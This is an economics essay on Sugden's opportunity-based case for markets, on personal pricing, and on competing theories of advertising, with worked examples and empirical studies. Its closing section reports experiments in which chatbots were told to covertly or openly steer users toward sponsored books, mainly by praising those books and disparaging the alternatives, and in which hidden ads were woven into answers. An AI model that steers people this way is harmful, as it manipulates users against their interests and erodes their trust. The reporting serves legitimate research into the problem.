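Sugden starts from evidence that people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter. His paper *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* describes an experiment in which the economist Jack Knetsch gave each participant a coffee mug and shortly afterwards offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar. Of these participants, 89% kept the mug. When Knetsch gave similar people the chocolate first, 90% kept the chocolate. Many participants seem to have preferred whichever item they had been holding for a few minutes.

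Behavioural economists such as Richard Thaler, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, call effects like this biases, and want policy to steer people towards what they would have chosen without them. Sugden objects that a bias has to be a departure from some standard. When two lines of equal length look unequal, measuring them with a ruler shows the mistake, but no such measurement can show that someone is wrong to prefer a mug to chocolate. He thinks these writers imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

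Bernheim and Rangel's theory is more careful because it sets choices aside only when people misunderstood their options. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts this for simple cases, such as a woman who picks a box of pears because she misremembers what is in it. He disagrees about a study in which Bernheim and colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. When people didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the final payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. This isn't very convincing, because someone who doesn't realize that 5% a year for thirty years will more than quadruple her money is missing a fact about how much she will be able to spend.

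Sugden's positive argument is easier to accept. Suppose a woman of 30 is choosing a pension. She doesn't know whether at 70 she will want to travel the world or leave her money to a home for stray dogs, but she knows that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. Sugden thinks citizens should judge markets in the same way, by the opportunities they provide. His approach is contractarian, meaning that he offers reasons to citizens who might agree on rules for their economy, rather than advice to a planner on how to maximise their welfare.

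### The two opportunity criteria

The simplest form of the idea concerns one person. *Opportunity, not Welfare* (van Emmerick and Dold, 2022) repeats the book's example of two airlines. One offers water, orange juice or coffee, and the other offers all of these and beer. The second gives a passenger more opportunity, whatever she turns out to want.

In a whole economy, one person's options depend on what other people do. If a thousand families decide to move to the seaside, house prices there will rise and everyone else will be able to afford less. Since a market can't protect everyone's options from other people's choices, Sugden asks whether it prevents any group of people from making a trade among themselves that they might all want.

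Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, makes this precise for an economy in which people trade goods they already own. Let *qᵢ* be a trade by person *i*, which lists how much of each good, including money, she gains or gives up. Let *Oᵢ* be the set of trades open to her. He needs two definitions:

- A combination of trades is feasible for a group *S* if the members' gains and losses cancel out for every good, so that Σ*qᵢ* = 0 when we add up over the group.
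- A trade is dominated if *Oᵢ* contains another trade that leaves her with more money and the same amount of everything else.

An economy satisfies the Strong Opportunity Criterion if the market clears, meaning that the trades people actually choose are feasible together, and if the following holds for every group *S* and every combination of trades that is feasible for it:

*qᵢ* ∈ *Oᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, or *qᵢ* is dominated in *Oᵢ* for some *i* in *S*.

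The members of any group can make any trade that their combined goods allow, unless at least one of them could get the same goods on better terms. The ordinary Opportunity Criterion requires this only for the group that contains everyone.

Suppose the government takes £100 from one person and gives it to another, and the two then trade at market prices. The economy can still satisfy the ordinary criterion, but it fails the strong one, because the person who pays the tax is a group of one and can't keep what she started with. Neither criterion tests whether people started with a fair share.

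Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium satisfies the strong criterion, and therefore the ordinary one too. Take any group and any feasible combination of trades, and let *p* be the market prices. The goods only change hands within the group, so the trades have a total value of zero:

Σ*p·qᵢ* = *p·*Σ*qᵢ* = 0

A member whose trade has a negative value gives up more than she receives. She could make the same changes to her other goods at market prices and have money left over, so her trade is dominated. If nobody's trade has a negative value, every trade must be worth zero, and each member can make hers at market prices. The criterion holds in both cases.

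Unlike the proof of the first welfare theorem, Sugden's proof doesn't use anybody's ranking of the goods. It assumes only that people prefer more money to less, so their other wants can be inconsistent or change by the hour. To show that market-clearing prices exist, Sugden needs further assumptions about how people respond to prices, such as that a small change in price never makes total demand jump.

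### Personal prices

The strong criterion can fail when people face different prices. Suppose Carla can buy or sell jars of honey at £3 each, while Dan can buy or sell them at £5. If Carla sold Dan a jar for £4, she would get £1 more than her own price and he would pay £1 less than his. Their two trades are feasible together, since he pays the £4 she receives and gets the jar she gives up. But neither trade is available at the prices they face. The economy therefore fails the criterion, because neither trade is dominated either: each is better than the terms that person has.

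In Sugden's own, slightly different example with the same numbers, one person can buy at £3 and sell at £5, while the other has to buy at £5 and sell at £3. If they are the only two people, the economy passes, because the first person already has better terms than a trade at £4 would give. If there are two people on the bad terms, the economy fails, because they could both gain by trading with each other at £4. Sugden proves that if an economy grows by adding exact copies of everyone in it, only arrangements very close to a single price for everybody continue to pass.

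An online shop can use software to estimate what each customer will pay and set her price accordingly. If it charges Carla £3 for honey and Dan £5, Carla can buy a jar and sell it to him for £4. If enough people do this, the shop will end up charging everyone about the same. Personalized prices should last longer for things that customers can't resell, such as insurance or a plane ticket in someone's name. They may also last if neither Carla nor Dan finds out what the other was charged.

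Sugden (2025), in *The market as a public space*, argues for a presumption against personal prices, both in business ethics and in regulation. He compares them with the price tags that large department stores such as Le Bon Marché in Paris began to use in the mid-nineteenth century. Price tags let customers compare goods without haggling, and showing an interest in a coat didn't make it more expensive. A hotel takes this protection away if it charges more before a big match to people who have searched for football. The protection matters particularly to Sugden because he thinks people often work out what they want by browsing, and they can't browse freely if it may cost them money.

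Personal prices can also create opportunities, though. Suppose a recording costs £10 to make and nothing to copy. Carla would pay up to £8 for it and Dan up to £4. At £8 only Carla buys it, and at £4 they both do, so the seller can collect at most £8 and won't make the recording. If the seller charges Carla £7 and Dan £3, it can cover its costs and both of them gain. Sugden accepts that such cases exist, but replies that sellers can often get a similar result by offering everyone a choice of versions, as railways do with peak and off-peak tickets. He also accepts that good reasons can override his presumption, and mentions discounts for people on low incomes as a possible case.

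### The responsible agent

A trader might exploit inconsistent wants by selling a woman a cruise, then selling her the camping holiday she gave up, making a profit each time. Economists call this a money pump. When a cruise company and a tent maker took turns changing the woman's tastes, each switch could cost her up to £400. Sugden (2004) models traders who compete to profit from people with incoherent preferences, and suggests that the overall effects of money pumps are benign. Competition makes this plausible because if several companies sell much the same cruise, none can charge her £400 above cost without another undercutting it. She still has to pay the seller's costs for each switch, and she has much less protection if she deals with only one seller.

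Sugden argues that she should be glad to have the option of switching because she can think of herself as a responsible agent, someone who treats her past, present and future actions as her own. She may wish she hadn't booked the cruise, but she doesn't conclude that somebody should have stopped her. She doesn't know what she will want next year, but whatever she chooses will be her own choice, so she wants to keep her options open.

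Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and preference learning*, doubts that Sugden offers a convincing role model. According to Schubert, Sugden assumes that people who are unsure about their future preferences will reject any kind of self-constraint, an assumption that lacks psychological substance. This objection is serious because Sugden's theory is supposed to win the agreement of ordinary citizens. People who know that their tastes will change may care how they change. A man who wants to become a keen reader might get rid of his television because what he does in the evenings this year will affect what he enjoys next year.

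Sugden argues that people rarely want to constrain themselves, and that we shouldn't confuse constraints with resolutions. A woman who resolves to eat less cake doesn't necessarily want anyone to lock the kitchen. Van Emmerick and Dold add that the opportunity criterion is meant for law and public policy, so she is free to lock the kitchen herself, just as a man can get rid of his television without a law against televisions.

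That leaves people who want to resist something and can't. Thaler and Sunstein describe a person as a far-sighted Planner and an impulsive Doer. In one of their examples, travellers at Chicago's O'Hare Airport are going to buy fruit and yogurt but change their minds when they smell a Cinnabon bakery. In a paper on paternalism, Sugden writes that entrepreneurs try to anticipate what people will want as Doers, not what they prefer as Planners. McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, find that competitive markets give people maximal opportunity even when their selves at different times seem to disagree, by letting those selves trade with each other. But this may not reassure a traveller who buys a cinnamon roll and regrets it an hour later.

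In his response to critics, Sugden conceded that the book had little to say about people who admit to self-control problems, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common such problems are. He also accepted that someone who foresees such a problem might want to limit their own future options. Addictive products are the obvious candidates for an exception, since some users say they want help resisting them. How many other products would qualify depends on the evidence about habit and self-control.

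### Whether options are enough

*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction, but argues that people need "agentic capabilities" as well as options if they are to feel in control of what they do. The argument draws on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people do better when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Suppose a man has access to nearly every film ever made, and an assistant always picks one for him. He has far more choice than a cinema-goer in 1958, but after a few years he may have little idea which films he likes.

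Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo made a similar criticism of the book. Sugden agreed that a sense of autonomy and competence contributes to most people's well-being, but he thought people could pursue it, like health, through their own choices, for example by taking an interesting job instead of a better-paid one. He didn't think a theory of what markets are for had to include advice on how to do that.

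The man with the films could take Sugden's advice and turn off the recommendations. That is a good answer if he can still choose for himself, but less so if he has relied on the assistant for so long that he no longer knows how to find a film he would enjoy. The opportunity criterion would not reflect this loss, because it counts only the films he could watch.

### Wants that sellers create

Sugden's criterion takes no account of where wants come from. This is sometimes an advantage, because persuading people to be content with a closed market can't make that market pass. Suppose a law forbids Ann and Ben to swap their coffee and tea. A stranger who persuades them to like the drinks they already have can make the result Pareto efficient, but he can't make it satisfy the Opportunity Criterion, because the swap is still feasible, still forbidden, and something they might conceivably want.

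But if all the trades are open, then under the criterion, persuasion isn't a harm. The cruise company's campaign changes what the woman wants but not her options. The same is true of the assistant that gets a man interested in birdwatching, whether or not a binocular maker paid for the suggestion.

Wants that sellers create also weaken the comparison with a pension. Suppose the pension company owns a cruise line and plans to spend the next forty years teaching its customers to love cruises. The woman of 30 would still prefer a larger pension to a smaller one, other things being equal. But she might accept a slightly smaller pension from a company that would leave her tastes alone. Keeping her options open protects her against tastes that change for reasons nobody controls. If a company is trying to change them, she may also want to limit what it can do.

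Sugden would probably reply that the woman has no true preferences for the company to distort. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that manipulation and deception are intrinsic to markets. Sugden answers them, and behavioural economists generally, by saying that people can value a market that lets them get what they want and will pay for, whether or not their wants are rational. He also says that people's thoughts about what matters in life depend on context just as much as their choices between goods do. If so, her objection to the company's plans might disappear in a different setting.

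However, the mug experiment also supports the other side. If people's choices can depend on what they have been holding for a few minutes, a seller who controls the setting may be able to influence them a lot. A person can object to this even if she has no true preferences, because she may not want a company to decide what she has left undecided.

Sugden has conceded part of this point. Dold and Rizzo gave the example of a hypermarket that opens in a small German town. Sugden accepted that the store might shape its customers' tastes, and that these tastes might then spread to other residents and reduce their sense of agency even though they had chosen nothing. He admitted that his book had not considered this possibility. Galbraith had described much the same process as emulation.

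He also suggested that residents might vote to keep their traditional shops but prefer the hypermarket when they shop. He said he was addressing people as participants in markets, and didn't claim that their preferences as shoppers had more authority than their preferences as voters. His theory therefore gives citizens no reason to restrict non-deceptive persuasion by AI, but still allows them to vote for restrictions.

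### Does hidden steering reduce opportunity?

In Sugden's formal model, hidden steering leaves opportunity unchanged, because a trade belongs to a person's opportunity set, *Oᵢ*, if she is free to make it, even if she has never heard of it. Van Emmerick and Dold use a more practical definition, which includes only the options she can effectively choose from. They cite research that found Amazon's customers typically consider about 10 to 15 options for a given good, and that its recommendations strongly influence which one they buy. By this definition, a customer may have few options on a site with millions of products. If an assistant mentions three holidays out of three hundred to a customer who doesn't know about the others, she effectively has three options.

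Sugden's recent work goes some way towards this view. In the 2025 paper, he says it is morally important that consumers can identify the opportunities open to them. Lyons and Sugden also say, in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, that firms must not deceive customers or hinder them from leaving or buying elsewhere. Firms must not knowingly exploit people whose ability to understand an offer or look for others is observably impaired. Lyons and Sugden say that a booking site deceives its customers if it gives more prominence to suppliers who pay higher commission and doesn't disclose this. By the same reasoning, the binocular maker's secret payment to the assistant would be unfair.

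If the assistant disclosed the payment, Sugden would probably have no further objection. He regards non-deceptive persuasion as legitimate in markets, as it is in politics or religion, and he allows firms to aim their advertising at the groups it is most likely to influence. His presumption against personal offers concerns prices and other terms, so a company that charges everyone £5 but gives each customer a different sales pitch would comply with it.

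The gym that contacts a member on Sunday evenings, when she feels worst about her body, is a harder case. Suppose she knows how it uses her data, pays the same price as everyone else, and can cancel easily. She understands the offer, so the gym seems to satisfy all of Lyons and Sugden's conditions. They say it isn't unfair for a firm to present its offers in the most attractive light to maximise profit. Klenk would still call the gym's approach careless influence, and therefore manipulation.

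Sugden could add that a member who believes she simply decided to renew hasn't lost any autonomy, which he defines as a person's subjective sense of being in control of her actions. This definition fits ordinary habits and impulses, and Sugden is right that acting on them doesn't make someone a puppet. But it works badly for hidden influence, because the better a seller hides what it is doing, the more in control the customer will feel.

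Lyons and Sugden's rule against deception might cover some of these cases, but it depends on what they call normal expectations, roughly accurate beliefs that most customers hold about how firms in a market behave. An assistant that quietly favours a sponsor deceives people if most of them expect it to be impartial, but the same recommendation may be fair once most people know that assistants favour sponsors. This standard is reasonable for a flea market, where buyers know to be careful and can go to a shop instead. It would be less reasonable if every assistant had a sponsor, because a woman who knew this would still not know which holidays her assistant had left out, and she would have no impartial assistant to ask.

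## Advertising as information, persuasion or part of the product

Sugden would let companies persuade people as long as they don't deceive them. Economists have argued for about a century over whether such persuasion helps or harms people, mainly because they disagree about why advertising works. If people had fixed preferences and knew everything about what was for sale, they would have no reason to respond to advertising. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003) sorts the explanations into three views. On the persuasive view, advertising changes what people want. On the informative view, it tells them something useful. On the complementary view, it is part of what they buy, much as gift wrapping is part of a present.

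### Why people respond

Most economists who wrote about advertising in the first half of the twentieth century held the persuasive view. Braithwaite argued in 1928 that advertising leads people to buy things that, judged by their earlier tastes, are worth less to them than they pay. She showed that, by this standard, a monopolist's advertising can benefit buyers only if it also lowers the price, which can happen when higher sales make a product cheaper to produce. Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1950 that people rarely pay for advertisements separately, so we can't tell from a market how much advertising they want. He accepted that advertisements can inform people, but the information comes from sellers, and he thought most advertising was persuasive.

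The informative view took hold in the 1960s, especially among Chicago economists. George Stigler argued that finding out who sells what, and at what price, takes time that advertising can save. This explains advertisements that list prices better than those that show a film star holding a tin of soup. Phillip Nelson answered, in articles from 1970 and 1974, that an advertisement can be informative even if it contains no facts about the product. Shoppers can see whether a coat fits before they buy it, but they can't tell whether they will like a soup until they have eaten it. A company with a good soup has more to gain from getting people to try it, because they will come back for more, so heavy advertising is a sign of good soup. Nelson argued that shoppers don't need to work this out, because as long as they respond to advertising, the companies with the best products have the most reason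 to pay for it.

Richard Schmalensee objected that a bad soup may be cheaper to make, so its maker could earn more from each new customer and have more reason to advertise. Nelson's evidence is also consistent with persuasion. He found that companies advertise more heavily when people have to try a product to judge it, and that they then favour television over magazines, which have more room for facts. A company that wanted to persuade people with attractive images would probably do the same, since buyers can't check its claims in the shop.

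Informing people that a product exists is easier to model. Suppose a company sends *A* advertisements at random to *N* people who would otherwise never hear of its product. If *N* is large, each person's chance of getting at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*A*/*N*). An average of one advertisement per person reaches about 63% of them. A second per person adds only 23 percentage points, because most of these advertisements go to people who already know. In the 1970s, Gerard Butters used the same idea to model a whole market in which people learn about sellers and prices only from the advertisements that reach them. Economists still disagree about whether competing firms send too many such advertisements or too few. Creane finds too few, even when every consumer gets at least one.

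*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) keeps preferences fixed and treats an advertisement as a good that makes the advertised product more valuable to the person who sees it. A commercial with a famous athlete, for example, may make a pair of running shoes more fun to wear. People needn't enjoy the commercial itself. A television station can compensate viewers who dislike it with a free programme, and anyone who keeps watching has accepted the exchange. Bagwell objects that people don't agree to see some advertisements, such as those on passing buses.

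The theory can also count mistakes as benefits. In an earlier version, Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising makes a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more out of a product. If the household is wrong, an economist seems to have little reason to count the extra benefit it imagines as part of its welfare.

### The same sales, different verdicts

Suppose only one company makes a certain shampoo, and the bottles cost nothing to produce. If it charges *P* pounds a bottle, it sells *Q* thousand bottles, where

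*P = 10 − Q*

It earns most by selling 5 thousand bottles at £5, for a profit of 25. (Totals here are in thousands of pounds.) An advertising campaign would raise demand to

*P = 12 − Q*

The company would then sell 6 thousand bottles at £6 and earn £36 thousand, before paying for the campaign. That is £11 thousand more than it would earn without the campaign, so it will run the campaign if the cost, *K*, is less than that. Suppose *K* is £8 thousand.

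We can measure what the shampoo is worth to its buyers by adding up the most they would have paid for each bottle. By the old taste, this is 10*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is 37.5 for 5 thousand bottles and 42 for 6 thousand, so the campaign adds 4.5. By the new taste, it is 12*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is 47.5 and 54, so the campaign adds 6.5. The campaign cost 8, so it was wasteful by either taste, unlike the switch from camping to a cruise, which was an improvement by one taste and a loss by the other.

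Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman made this argument in 1978. They showed that if a monopolist's advertising raises its price, it advertises too much, whether judged by consumers' tastes before or after the advertising. The shampoo company still runs its campaign because 5 of the 11 it gains is a transfer from buyers, who pay £1 more for bottles they would have bought without any advertising.

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the calculation should include any direct benefit people get from advertising. If the campaign makes the shampoo feel more glamorous to use, people also get more out of the 5 thousand bottles they would have bought anyway. If this extra enjoyment is worth £2 a bottle, it adds another 10. Total value then rises from 37.5 to 54, so the campaign is well worth its cost. The company might even advertise too little, since it would turn down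 a campaign that cost 14 and added 16.5 in total value.

This objection compares a figure from the old demand line with one from the new, which von Weizsäcker refused to do. The comparison makes sense if people's tastes have stayed the same and they are getting something extra, as Becker and Murphy assume. But people might also pay £2 more because the campaign has made them embarrassed about their hair. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements can work by making people discontented with what they have. Suppose 10 thousand people see the campaign, and each now feels £2 worse off unless she uses the shampoo. Demand rises to the same line. But the buyers get only the £42 thousand that the bottles were worth to them before, and the 4 thousand people who don't buy lose £8 thousand between them. Total value falls from £37.5 thousand to £34 thousand,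 before subtracting the cost of the campaign.

Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a different gap in Dixit and Norman's argument, which appears when there is more than one buyer. Suppose the campaign has no effect on people who already like the shampoo, but gives 2 thousand others a taste for it so strong that they would pay between £10 and £12. Demand again rises to *P = 12 − Q*. By the new tastes, Dixit and Norman would value the original 5 thousand bottles at 47.5, but this assumes that the people who now want the shampoo most already had it. In fact they had none, and the bottles were worth only 37.5 to the people who bought them. The campaign therefore adds 16.5 by the new tastes. By the old tastes, it reduces total value by 5.5, because the higher price puts off a thousand existing customers, and the new customers add no value because they had no interest in the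 shampoo before.

The gain would also be 16.5 if those 2 thousand people had always wanted such a shampoo but had never heard of this one, and there would be no change of taste to argue about. But even truthful advertising can be wasteful. Existing customers who learn from the campaign that the shampoo prevents dandruff were already getting that benefit, so only the extra thousand bottles, worth 6.5, count as a gain from the campaign.

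| What the campaign does | Value before | Value after | Net gain when *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes everyone's taste, judged by the old taste | 37.5 | 42 | −3.5 |
| Changes everyone's taste, judged by the new taste | 47.5 | 54 | −1.5 |
| Tells people about a benefit that buyers already had | 47.5 | 54 | −1.5 |
| Tells 2 thousand keen buyers that the shampoo exists | 37.5 | 54 | 8.5 |
| Makes the shampoo more enjoyable to use | 37.5 | 54 | 8.5 |
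| Makes people feel worse without it | 37.5 | 34 | −11.5 |

In every row, the company sells 5,000 bottles at £5 before the campaign and 6,000 at £6 after it. An economist who knows only prices and sales can't tell the rows apart.

### What pharmacists buy

Experts know more about a product than any advertisement could tell them, so their purchases can help show how advertising affects other shoppers. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirins and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compared how often experts and other shoppers paid extra for brands like this. If heavy advertising is a sign of quality, or if the brand makes the pills more comforting to take, pharmacists should be at least as willing as anyone else to buy it. But if other shoppers overestimate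 the brand, pharmacists should buy it less.

The researchers used records from American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. They also asked people about their jobs and asked them to identify the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%. National brands made up 26% of the headache pills the average household bought, but 9% of those pharmacists bought.

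The gap seems to reflect pharmacists' knowledge more than their other characteristics. Among people with similar incomes and other demographics who used the same chain in the same area and quarter, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to choose the store's own brand. Medical training made a sizable difference even among people who no longer had a job, so free samples at work don't explain the gap. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were just as safe, working in health care made little difference.

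This suggests that many people who pay extra for a branded headache pill are making a mistake. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose as pharmacists and doctors do, and prices stayed the same, the national headache brands would lose half their profits before fixed costs. But if believing in Bayer makes it relieve headaches better, people who learn the truth may lose some of that relief. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't account for this.

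For food, by contrast, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average across 241 kinds of food and drink. The difference was larger for some staples. Chefs chose store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper. Perhaps some branded foods do taste better, or perhaps chefs enjoy a familiar brand as much as everyone else does. Either way, most people who buy these brands don't seem to be making a mistake. Advertising may still have persuaded them, because it can give a chef a taste for a particular cola without giving her false beliefs about it.

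The study is mainly about brands, and people may trust Bayer simply because their parents bought it. But among health products, knowledge made a bigger difference in the categories with the most advertising, which suggests that advertising may play a part.

### How much television advertising sells

Why advertising works matters less if it has little effect on sales. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimates how TV advertising affected the sales of 288 large American brands, mostly of groceries and other household goods, from 2010 to 2014.

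Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so a simple comparison of advertising with sales exaggerates advertising's effect. But they buy as much as 80% of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week and city in which a commercial runs are partly accidental. Shapiro and colleagues used this accidental variation to estimate advertising's effect on sales, after allowing for differences between stores, the time of year, national trends and prices. As a check, they compared counties on either side of the border between two television markets, where people in one county may see more commercials than their neighbours. The results were nearly the same.

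For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, including later sales. At that rate, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more, whereas the invented shampoo campaign raised sales by 20%. For two-thirds of the brands, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Assuming companies keep 30% of the retail price as profit on each sale, they estimate that an average week's advertising lost money for 88% of the brands. Only about a third made more profit with all their advertising than they would have with none.

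These results weaken Galbraith's case, because his main evidence was how much companies spent. A large budget shows that managers believe advertising works, but they may be wrong. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers rely on inflated estimates, and that others fear for their careers if anyone shows that their campaigns don't pay. Experiments from the 1980s, which assigned commercials to households at random, found a larger but still small average effect of 0.05% for established products.

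The findings may not apply to new products. People probably learn little from another commercial for a soft drink they have known since childhood, but they could learn a lot from the first commercial for a new one. The findings also don't show whether decades of commercials have made people want soft drinks in the first place. Bagwell finds mixed evidence for Galbraith's claim that rivals' advertising together raises total demand for the type of product they sell. One study found that advertising raised total sales of oranges in the United States, but another found no such effect for instant coffee in Britain.

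Bagwell also cites research showing that advertising's effect on a brand's own sales mostly fades within six to nine months. Bowles holds that a preference has to last, so by his standard much of this advertising probably reminds people of a product without changing their tastes.

### An advertisement for one person

Shapiro and colleagues suggest that advertising may become more profitable as companies learn to target individuals. A chatbot could go further and write a new advertisement for each person while talking to her. Whether she benefits depends partly on why the advertisement works.

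An advertisement from an AI assistant could be far more informative than a commercial. A woman who tells an assistant that her scalp itches could learn which shampoos don't contain the ingredient that irritates it. The assistant can also avoid repeating what it has already told her. Nelson expected companies to aim their advertising at the people who would value a product most, which helps buyers find what suits them. But companies have reason to aim at whoever brings in the most money, and these may be people who give in easily.

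However, the advertisement would be a worse sign of quality. An expensive campaign is reassuring only if a company with a bad product couldn't afford it, because its customers wouldn't come back. If a private message costs almost nothing to write, that company can send one too.

Private advertising is also less suited to creating prestige. A watch impresses the neighbours only if they know that it is expensive, which they may have learned from advertisements. An assistant can tell a man that people admire the watch, but a private conversation doesn't make anyone else admire it. The conversation might add to his enjoyment in another way, such as by teaching him how the mechanism works. Becker and Murphy's theory would then fit well, since the advertisement would help him get more out of the watch.

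Their point about free programmes could apply to an assistant that is free because it shows labelled advertisements. A provider could find out how much people dislike the advertisements by seeing what they would pay for a version without them. This doesn't work when the advertisement is part of the answer. If a company has paid for the shampoo recommendation and the woman doesn't know it, she can't decide whether the assistant's help makes up for the advertising.

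The shampoo campaign would also be judged differently if persuasion cost less. By Dixit and Norman's reasoning, it was wasteful because it cost 8, more than the extra shampoo was worth. If an assistant could raise demand by the same amount at a cost of 1, the campaign would add 3.5 to total value by the old taste and 5.5 by the new one. But the company would gain 10, and its customers would lose 6.5 by the old taste or 4.5 by the new one, mostly because they would pay more for shampoo they would have bought anyway. An economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses would approve of the campaign, even though it would leave customers worse off by either taste.

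## How far chatbots can steer what people buy

The cheaper version of the shampoo campaign assumed that an AI assistant could persuade people as well as an expensive campaign. Three Princeton researchers tested a similar idea with books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. The researchers secretly and randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, and promoted these in different ways.

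### The book experiment

Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed the sponsored books first. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which looked up five matching books at a time, one of them sponsored. It ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. There were four versions of the chatbot:

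- **Placement:** it showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the researchers also told it to talk people into choosing the sponsored book.
- **Labelled persuasion:** it did the same, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers told it to persuade people without letting them notice.

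Participants then said which books, if any, the system had seemed to favour. The detection score below is the average share of named books that were actually sponsored, with participants who noticed nothing scored as zero. The last column concerns an offer of cash instead of the book.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
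| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so putting these books first made little difference. The instruction to persuade had a large effect. The fairest way to measure it is to compare the first two versions of the chatbot, which differed only in that instruction. The share of people who chose a sponsored book rose from 26.8% without it to 61.2% with it. If the instruction put nobody off the sponsored books, it led nearly half the people who would otherwise have chosen something else to choose one. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

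Salvi and colleagues also found that the models nearly always praised the sponsored book in glowing terms and often told the reader why it suited her. They rarely made claims that were demonstrably false. But the best predictors of a reader choosing the sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A model might call the sponsored thriller gripping and describe its rival as a solid police story that starts slowly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. If these tactics do influence choices, being suspicious of praise isn't much protection, because a reader who discounts the praise may still believe the criticism of the alternatives.

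### What labels and concealment changed

The label and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a true reduction of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels do nothing. Even with the label, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as when the chatbot only placed them first.

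Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label showed people which book had a sponsor but didn't help them recognize the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. It also didn't disclose that the chatbot was playing down the other four books. A more charitable explanation is that people saw the label and decided that the book still sounded good, which would be reasonable. The detection score of 35.1% seems strangely low for people who were shown labels, but they may not have thought of open promotion as bias.

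Either way, the result counts against the idea that disclosure solves the problem. The labelled chatbot changed people's choices almost as much as the unlabelled one, even though it hid much less. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which describes the labelled chatbot less well, and Sugden would probably accept it as long as it didn't deceive anyone. Klenk's definition fits this case better, because a chatbot that argues for a book chosen at random plainly does so whether or not its reasons are good.

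When the models tried to hide their persuasion, they tailored their praise less, described the other books more fully, and persuaded fewer people. Only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the models persuaded without hiding it. Concealed persuasion still beat placement by 14 points.

An earlier experiment also found that people overlook labels. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some got answers with advertisements woven into them, either unlabelled or with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly than answers without any, even though the advertisements made the chatbot slightly worse at some tasks.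 Once they knew about the advertising, many called it manipulative.

Tang and Shin (2026) write in a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. But their evidence is mostly self-reported, and nobody in the study had to buy or choose a product. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old. The study is better evidence that people miss advertisements inside answers than that the advertisements lead them to buy products.

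### Choices, tastes and benefits

A chatbot that steers a purchase could affect what someone chooses, her lasting tastes, and whether she ends up better or worse off. The book experiment directly measured the effect on choice.

The study didn't measure whether participants' tastes changed. They typically finished in about 11 minutes, and the researchers didn't contact them again. Suppose the chatbot persuades a woman who reads crime novels to buy a historical novel. She might love it and buy ten more, or she might never open it. To find out whether her taste had changed by Bowles's standard, researchers would have to look at what she bought months later without the chatbot.

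The researchers came closer to measuring the third effect by offering each participant a choice between the book and $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models produced real conviction. The result does suggest that steered participants valued their books about as much as everyone else did. But they chose after the chatbot had praised the book, so, as with the cruise company's campaign, they may have been judging it by a taste that the persuasion itself produced.

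The offer also shows how little most participants cared. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar. It is presumably easier to change someone's mind about something they would give up for a dollar than about a car or a pension.

The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. This is close to Geuss's test of whether people still want something after learning where the want came from. In the three persuasion conditions, about a third of participants had kept the book the first time, and that share fell by about 5 points. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds, so most of the wants passed the test.

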